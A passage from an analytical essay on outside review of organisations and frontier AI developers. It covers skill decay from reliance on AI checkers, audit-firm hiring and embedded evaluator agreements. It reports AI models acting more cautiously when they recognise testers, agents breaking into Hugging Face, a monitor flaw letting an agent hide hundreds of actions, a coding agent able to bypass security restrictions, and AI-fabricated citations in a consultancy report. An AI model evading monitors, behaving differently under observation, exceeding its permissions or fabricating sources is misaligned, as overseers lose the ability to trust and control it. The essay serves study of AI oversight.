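| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the total evidence is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16, or 16.73. Its square root is about 4.09, and subtracting 1.645 leaves 2.445, which corresponds to a detection rate of 99.3 percent. When the checker fails, the total is only 0.73. Its square root is about 0.85, subtracting 1.645 gives −0.79, and the detection rate falls to 21.5 percent.

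The organisation with the best checker is acting reasonably by its own standards. Over a long simulated history that includes failures, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0 percent. Most managers would choose the better checker if errors do similar damage whenever they occur, but they should also pay to keep more skill if one error during an interruption could be catastrophic.

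An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. A simple emergency measure is to accept more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker raises its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, it detects 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent, but its staff have to investigate four times as many false alarms.

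These numbers are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the frequency of failures. The central result also assumes that people and tools can replace each other. If a better tool made expert judgement more valuable, for instance by producing results that only an expert could interpret, an organisation might keep more skill.

The model's result applies to the outside reviewer as well as to its clients. A review firm with an excellent tool has the same reason as its clients to let its staff's unaided skill fade. A client whose own checking tool fails can then turn to the reviewer only if the reviewer's tool still works, which it won't if both use the same tool.

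### How many experts a review firm needs in reserve

Gan and Gan calculate that, with a four-period training delay, an organisation must start with a capability stock of about 1.372 to stay at or above the 1 it needs. If it started with exactly 1 and lost 10 percent each period, it would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before new training helped, so it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³. The loss rate is again only an assumption.

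A review firm that needs 100 working reviewers and loses 10 percent of them a year has to employ about 137, unless it already has replacements in training. If ten trainees qualify every year, they replace the ten reviewers who leave, and the firm needs no surplus.

Now suppose the firm stops recruiting trainees in 2026 because AI can do their work. The trainees it already has continue to qualify, so it still has 100 reviewers in 2029, and clients would see nothing wrong for those first three years. In 2030 it has 90. Even if it reopens the programme that year, the number of reviewers falls to about 66 by 2033, because the first new recruits don't qualify until 2034.

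The firm could instead hire experienced reviewers from a rival. Gan and Gan correctly count such hires as a gain for the organisation that makes them. But the rival loses those reviewers, so recruitment can't fill the gap across the profession unless it brings in people from outside reviewing.

Having many clients makes the reserve harder to judge. Five specialists can give each of 100 firms ten days a year only if the firms need them at different times. If all 100 rely on the same AI tool and it fails, they may all need their ten days in the same month. Five specialists can work about 100 days in a month, enough for ten firms. Serving all 100 would take about 50 specialists.

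A review firm could sell guaranteed help in an emergency and use the fees to keep more people on staff. The guarantee is a private good, so a market can supply it. But a client can't easily check how many others have bought the same guarantee, and may not discover until the tool fails that the firm has promised the same five people to everyone. Such a firm will have lower costs than one that keeps 50.

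### Hiring at the large accounting firms

The Big Four have long trained people for the rest of the economy as well as for themselves, so cuts in their graduate hiring would count against the fifth premise. In the UK, KPMG cut graduate recruitment by 33 percent, Deloitte by 18 percent, EY by 11 percent and PwC by 6 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Now it's getting serious* (2026). This is an opinion column, and its claim that AI caused the cuts comes from a recruitment company.

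PwC plans larger cuts in the United States, where it would reduce entry-level hiring by a third over three years, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Entrepreneur's *Accenture Employs 786,000 People*. It would hire 661 fewer audit associates by 2028, a 39 percent cut that implies a fall from about 1,700 to just over 1,000. PwC's US chief executive has said the firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

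PwC's UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, rejects the idea that AI is reducing hiring. He blames the recent weakness on the economy and expects recruitment across the industry to recover. The firm took on about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, roughly as many as the year before, according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*. PwC sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in denying that AI reduces hiring. A weak economy is still a plausible explanation, and two years of hiring data can't separate its effect from that of AI.

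The number of applicants for these jobs is more revealing. PwC UK received 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places in its 2026 intake, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). (The figures of 2,000 and 1,300 may cover different programmes.) Many will also have applied elsewhere, but the firm clearly wasn't short of candidates. Leading consultancies, including PwC, have also been freezing starting salaries.

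A market solution depends on higher pay bringing in more trainees, but these figures show a shortage of junior jobs. Higher salaries for senior auditors might attract even more applicants, but they would refill the pool of auditors only if they also led firms to create more of those jobs.

PwC's UK head of people, Phillippa O'Connor, told The Irish Times that the firm had chosen not to automate or move abroad some routine work, so that juniors could learn to recognise when accounts involve judgement. She said the firm had looked three to five years ahead and asked how it would train its future managers. In her view, PwC, one of the world's largest sellers of review, can't buy the skills it needs on the market and has to build them itself. This is good evidence that a private firm can keep training its own experts without a rule that forces it to.

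PwC may train too few people to meet the needs of the rest of the economy. It will want enough managers for itself, but it has less reason to train people who would have left for other businesses. Ward-Brennan reports that graduates are also leaving the Big Four more slowly after training because of AI and a weak economy. The firms could therefore keep themselves well staffed while supplying fewer experts to everyone else.

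The Big Four are also changing which experienced staff they recruit. *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that jobs requiring AI skills made up almost 7 percent of the firms' advertisements in six English-speaking countries in 2025, while audit jobs made up just under 3 percent. These figures exclude trainees, so they show where the firms are investing but not whether they are hiring fewer trainee auditors. Some of the new specialists build tools for auditors.

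### Whether fewer experts can check more

Fewer reviewers may be enough if AI makes each one more productive. O'Connor says a graduate trainee at PwC already does what a senior associate did three to five years ago, and METR has used AI agents to help with an investigation. If tools let each reviewer do three times as much work while the amount of work to review doubles, two-thirds as many reviewers would be enough. Cutting recruitment by about a third would then be reasonable. If the amount of work triples instead, as many reviewers would be needed as before.

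This calculation counts a reviewer as productive only if the work is still good. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published a study of how the six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms generally tracked staff use of the tools but didn't formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. The tools may well be improving audits, but a firm that doesn't measure their effect can't know how many experts it can safely do without.

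The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The published report cited works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee, and a corrected version of the report disclosed that the firm had used generative AI. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

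Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The reference looked normal to anyone who didn't know her work. This fits Lovett's argument that experience helps people catch plausible errors, though checking the library catalogue would also have worked. The case shows that neither a large reviewer nor its client could be relied on to notice the error, and that neither was paying the person who did. A single case can't show that Deloitte had too few experts.

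Using AI tools may also make experts worse at checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI systems for long periods weakens the skills needed to supervise them. People who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention, and experienced programmers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its automated tests. This is a position paper that draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly professional reviewers would lose their skills.

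A review firm could test, at modest cost, how much its staff depend on their usual tool. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound work, then testing staff with and without the tool and repeating the test over time. About 100 cases with errors and 100 without are enough to detect a large gap between the two conditions, but not a small decline from one period to the next. If the staff do almost as well without the tool, the firm can reasonably claim that fewer experts are checking more work. If their scores fall sharply, its clients are relying mainly on the tool, which they could probably rent for less.

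## The market for reviewing frontier AI developers in 2026

Outside review of the companies that build the most capable AI systems is only a few years old. These companies are also automating their own work, including some of the building and testing of new models. Outsiders can see little of what happens inside them, and until the autumn of 2026 hardly any law required them to give reviewers access. The market for reviewing them is therefore a good test of what a private market supplies under little regulation.

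### Who reviews the developers, and who pays

The best-known reviewers are small, and some don't charge. METR, a non-profit, takes no payment for assessing the risks of frontier AI, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce, also a non-profit, studies how models behave. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Goodfire is a company whose software analyses what happens inside a model.

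Other companies sell narrower services. Irregular tests models for hacking skills, and Vals AI scores them on tasks from fields such as law and finance. The large accounting firms also sell assurance on AI, mostly to businesses that use it.

Developers have wanted some outside review for years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4, in 2023. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as independent laboratories that had tested its models.

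This is only weak support for the second premise, that those who need oversight will pay for enough of it, because a free service can't show how much review developers would buy at full price. When a non-profit works unpaid, its donors cover the salaries. If four reviewers each cost $300,000 a year to employ, six weeks of their time costs about $140,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but the reviewers refuse the money to protect their independence.

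Another problem is that a reviewer could depend too heavily on one developer's fees. The international ethics code for accountants treats an auditor's independence as threatened when one listed client provides more than 15 percent of the auditor's fees for two years in a row. If all its clients paid the same, a reviewer would need at least seven to stay below that limit. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist reviewer might have to work for nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make reviewers less dependent on the companies they review.

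A reviewer that charges nothing can still lose its access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The remark is second-hand and she doesn't name the evaluators, but the incentive is clear. Donors support a group like METR partly because it has access to the companies, so a developer that shut it out could also cost it donations.

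Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would stop a developer from withholding an evaluator's fee, but the developer could still refuse to let the evaluator back in unless whoever ran the pool could also decide who got access.

### Review on the developer's terms

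In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Developers that gave reviewers greater access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms were rarely public. These developers could also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The best of this practice corresponds to the lowest of the four assurance levels that the paper proposes. Its many co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the paper is partly an account by reviewers of their own position.

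METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided a version without its usual safety restrictions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post.

A month earlier METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a review of several developers at once. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out the plan, proposing periodic assessments of whole companies rather than single models. For the review, each company shared its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored AI in its own work. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the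 public version.

These terms gave METR information it could not have got from outside, but they also leave readers unable to tell whether a fact is missing because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the model may do its worst damage while the developer is still using it internally, perhaps by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and testing the model can't show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

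In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models were more cautious when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, which newer models no longer do. A reviewer who only questions a model may therefore see it behave more cautiously than usual.

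To avoid this problem, reviewers can examine records of what the model did when it had no reason to suspect a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, favours this approach. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of past use don't help reviewers anticipate new problems. A thorough review probably needs both records and tests, and only the developer can supply the records.

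### Six days and 70,000 messages

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. According to Mother Jones, the team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which it accepts no payment.

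METR's report, published on August 26, describes about 1,200 AI agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. At one item a minute, three people sharing the reading would have needed almost 50 working days. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to its own AI agents, which the report describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

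Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out important details. Like the firms that hire outside reviewers, the reviewers were relying on automated work that they had too little time to check.

Checking a sample by hand would have solved only part of the problem. If a reviewer examines 200 of the agents' findings and 20 are wrong, the error rate is about 10 percent. But that rate doesn't count messages that the agents wrongly dismissed as unimportant, and somebody has to go back to the original messages to find those.

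Mother Jones concludes that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the researchers themselves reported the limitations the magazine describes. They were open about their methods, so readers can judge how far to trust the study.

In another, narrower exercise that summer, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found flaws in it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the work ran from July 21 to August 11. The researchers could consult OpenAI's code, its documents and some of its technical staff, but they worked on OpenAI's devices and with an escort.

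In three weeks, two visitors found several new vulnerabilities in one of OpenAI's systems, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. This is some of the best evidence for the first premise, that a firm can buy oversight from outside, because the weaknesses were serious and OpenAI's own engineers had built the system and were relying on it.

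OpenAI then had to fix the vulnerabilities. It told the reviewers that it had patched all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't reveal on their own that something had been removed, as evaluators could in some earlier reviews, but they said they expected more transparency in future.

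### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. He wrote that Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact proprietary, security-sensitive or legally privileged information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

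Such access would address many of the complaints about earlier reviews. An embedded evaluator could see a model during training, learn how the company responded to warnings and question the people involved. Chiodo told Krywko that talking to people was the most important part, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can do no more than an auditor with no documents.

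But Chiodo worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go drinking with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also doubts that companies can keep commercial and political motives out of their redactions.

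Nuclear regulators station inspectors permanently at power plants and face the same risk. But they can move inspectors between sites, and the operator can't remove an inspector for being difficult. An AI developer that voluntarily invites an evaluator can decline to renew the arrangement.

CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. This concern is reasonable because the same few organisations review several developers. An honest company therefore has reason to want some of the same restrictions on evaluators that a dishonest one would want.

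OpenAI began to fill in the details ten days after Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix a problem before they publish it. Security researchers routinely allow such a delay because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay needs a time limit, or a company can postpone bad news by making repairs slowly.

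In an open letter the same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for stronger terms, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, and developers to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety employees have.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI then dismissed three safety employees who had helped outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), republished by Boise State Public Radio.

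According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the official reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The three researchers say that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer.

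Both accounts could be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator see something important, and a company has to be able to enforce such rules. The dismissals also don't show that OpenAI wanted to hide a particular finding.

They may still affect what reviewers learn. Outsiders depend on people inside the company to tell them which records exist and which explanations are incomplete. If an engineer thinks a frank conversation carries a 2 percent chance of losing a job worth $1 million a year, the expected cost is $20,000 in the first year alone, and the engineer gains nothing in return. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both OpenAI and its employees.

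### What the four assessors may see, ask and publish

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four would work on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) or on the safeguards meant to catch models when they don't.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
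|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their training or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Its findings, once OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
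| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | What it learns as the work goes on |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their assignment is also the closest to an audit rather than an evaluation, because they will test four stated claims, such as that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use at OpenAI.

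A claim like that is hard to confirm, since finding no attempts in even a large sample of records can't rule out rare attempts. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The rules on interviews are stricter than those on documents. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem to the embedded evaluators in confidence.

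Apollo must also have an employee's claim confirmed before publishing it. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can report this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are missing, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, since engineers can be wrong about what other teams did. But it protects OpenAI most when records are poor, and poor records could themselves be a sign of trouble.

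Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any assessor's terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, were due to start six weeks on site in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, a valuable right because readers can learn from the refusals where to be suspicious.

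The agreement's one large gap is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one and Apollo argues that some of the gravest risks arise before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee does its job, somebody with power over the company will know about any problem Transluce finds, but customers and the public will have to trust the committee.

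METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under negotiation. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and its tasks include debugging. Such work may make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to review, and it gives outsiders little assurance unless Goodfire publishes unfavourable findings too.

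None of this access matches an employee's, as Transluce says in its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The reviews therefore leave out much of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit, which covers the organisation as well as its models.

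OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed that they intend to hold a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models, though the details aren't final. A first phase can reasonably be narrow, and thezvi, who is critical of the terms, still thinks OpenAI picked four good partners. When these agreements end and the reviewers ask for more, it should become clearer whether OpenAI is building up to what Altman promised or retreating from it.

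No law required OpenAI to sign any of the four. But it had joined a voluntary White House accord that called for outside assessment, and the week of the announcement, California sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control. Political pressure and a highly publicized failure seem to have done more than customers to create this demand, so it might weaken if public attention faded.

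### A standard for independence, and its loopholes

Reviewers have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist. Among other things, the developer under review must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

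Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard, though about 19 pages long, misses obvious conflicts of interest. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no.

Some outside reviewers have had ties to the developers they evaluate. In METR's November assessment of how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits a former OpenAI employee, and its checklist doesn't list his earlier job. A Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had a co-author who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the company's own safety document on that model.

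Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's published disclosures, so METR had disclosed more than the checklist required. That supports his criticism of the standard, but it is also to METR's credit. None of the examples shows that a conflict changed a finding.

He would borrow a rule from scientific journals. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Requiring reviewers to disclose where they used to work would exclude nobody, and each disclosure would take only a sentence. Some would object that reviewers of frontier AI have to come from the industry because few other people have the expertise, but this is a much stronger argument against banning former employees than against requiring disclosure.

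Ownership by a competitor is harder to handle. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the work. Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on its rival, or from what Goodfire's staff learn there. Nothing Bak-Coleman cites suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American cardiologists' associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

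He also points out that AEF-1 can't address the developer's control over future access. No form of disclosure could, because the evaluator hasn't done anything that it could disclose. The pressure this control puts on evaluators would ease only if someone other than the developer decided which of them got access again.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the forum's members, has worked both for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety work. A METR board member used to advise Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks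 how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the organisations that inspected those companies.

The comparison is fair for public trust, but it doesn't show how the funding would bias the results. A donor with shares in Anthropic may prefer good news about Anthropic, while one who gives because AI seems dangerous may prefer alarming results about every developer. METR's conflict policy contains a better test than the source of funds alone, though its weakness is that METR applies it to itself. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

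Members of the forum also work under the standard they wrote. Before 2002, American audit firms similarly reviewed one another, and they seldom found much wrong. The forum is more open than those firms were, since critics can read its standard and compare it with published checklists, as Bak-Coleman did. But no outside body can stop a member from reviewing if it ignores the standard.

### What new money can and can't buy

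Investors and developers value these organisations' skills. Goodfire raised $50 million in its 2025 funding round, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

These figures support part of the fourth premise, that new suppliers enter when demand rises. Two of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November, Transluce and Goodfire, were not among the independent laboratories it had named in 2025. Developers have more reviewers to choose from than they did a year earlier.

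But an investor in Goodfire is paying for technology that helps developers understand and improve their models. The company could grow tenfold by selling that technology without doing any more reviews for the public. The reported offer also shows how the supply of independent reviewers could shrink, since a developer that buys its reviewer makes the reviewer's experts its own employees.

Donations are a better sign of support for public review, but they don't immediately produce experienced reviewers. If funding doubles in a year and the number of qualified reviewers rises by only 20 percent, funding per reviewer rises by about 67 percent. Some of that money can pay for better tools and more support staff, which help. The rest will tend to raise salaries as organisations compete for the same people.

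Those people have to review many kinds of work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, even six very good people at OpenAI can examine only a small part of what the company does. An evaluator could hire more specialists, but most would have to come from developers or other evaluators, unless it trained them itself.

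More funding doesn't give reviewers access to developers. If a charity gave METR another $20 million, it could pay for years of additional work, but OpenAI would still decide which training run METR examined. New reviewers also have trouble getting access, because developers only admit credible reviewers, and reviewers need experience inside developers to become credible.

Much of the work still depends on a few people, such as the staff of METR. In 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed several developers for its Frontier Risk Report, investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested OpenAI's monitoring and assessed Anthropic's research. It then agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run. If METR fell out with OpenAI, another group might take over some of that work, but it would have to find qualified staff and persuade OpenAI to give it access.

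## Public rules for private reviewers

OpenAI decides which of its training runs METR may examine, but a legislature could take that decision away from developers. It could also require developers to buy reviews, set standards for reviewers, or change who chooses and pays them. Private firms would still do the reviewing, and the law would supply some of what the market lacks. Each of these rules would also create work for the government, which would need people capable of doing it.

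### Goals set by government, methods sold by firms

In the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, companies would have to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators working towards goals that the government sets. Besides auditing, these regulators could write detailed rules, demand data and fine clients that broke the rules. Their authority would come partly from their contracts with clients and partly from the government.

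The outcome a government sets can be a number or a principle. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might analyse driving data for signs of danger, while another might develop a way to adjust the cars' software. Carmakers could choose between them and switch later. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because a regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the government's target.

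Many existing standards specify much less about results. According to Hadfield and Clark, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to set objectives such as fairness but leaves the technical detail to the business. A Chinese standard for generative AI is more specific. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. An outsider can easily check whether a model passes, but a model that passes could still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

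Outcomes are hardest to measure where the worst harm is rare. Suppose a strict private regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a lax one's clients have a 5 percent chance. Over five years, the strict regulator has a 95 percent chance of seeing no disaster, and the lax one has a 77 percent chance. A government that waits for results can't reliably tell them apart, so it has to judge their methods.

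Hadfield and Clark suggest how this might work for biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed company for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and raise the standard as methods improved. This seems workable, but those experts would need to know nearly as much as the companies they license.

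Private regulators want to sell their services to the companies they regulate, so the two may work together to cheat the government. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and say that the government would have to measure results for itself and be willing to revoke licences. They think the government's job might still be easier than it is now, because it could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Competitors would also have a reason to report a private regulator that was winning clients by cheating.

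Private regulators might collude instead of competing, or one might come to dominate. Hadfield and Clark suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make it easy to switch regulators. But they also say that an industry of two or three developers would struggle to support competing regulators. If there are five developers and each private regulator needs three clients to cover its costs, there is room for only one regulator. Licences in several countries would help a regulator of hiring software find more clients, but they would help a regulator of frontier AI much less, because the same few companies sell their models in many countries.

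Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work, and government inspectors repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. A licensing scheme for private reviewers could fail in the same way if it had too little money or political support.

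Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate, so he has an interest in how such a law turns out. But the paper argues against letting the industry set its own goals.

### What to pay a private regulator for

Revoking a licence is drastic, so a government may first want a way to reward good work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways of doing so.

In the model, pairs of AI companies race to bring a new system to market. A company can take precautions, or skip them and work s times as fast, with a risk r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. This calculation sets the value of winning a safe race at 1 and ignores the small cost of precautions. Without regulation, two safe companies have an equal chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. A reckless company beats a safe one and expects (1 − r) × s, while the safe company gets nothing. Two reckless companies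 each expect half of (1 − r) × s.

In the paper's main example, s is 1.5 and r is 0.6, so (1 − r) × s is 0.6. If its rival is safe, a company expects 0.6 from being reckless and 0.5 from being safe. If its rival is reckless, it expects 0.3 from being reckless and nothing from being safe. Both companies are therefore reckless and expect 0.3 each, although they would expect 0.5 each if both were safe.

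With a careful private regulator, which catches 60 percent of reckless companies and slows them to half the speed of a safe one, both companies do better by taking precautions. But companies can see how careful their regulator is before they decide how to behave, so some will take precautions only under a careful one.

The government can't tell in advance which regulators are careful. Suppose careful work leaves a regulator $1 million worse off than careless work, which catches nobody, and the government has $1.2 million to offer. (The model uses arbitrary units.) Under what Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, the regulator earns the money by catching reckless companies. Under vigilant incentives, it receives the money at the start and loses it if the government discovers that it missed a reckless company.

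| How companies behave | Careful regulator, bounty | Careless regulator, bounty | Careful regulator, vigilant | Careless regulator, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Always reckless | −$0.28 million | $0 | −$0.57 million | $0 |
| Always safe | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |

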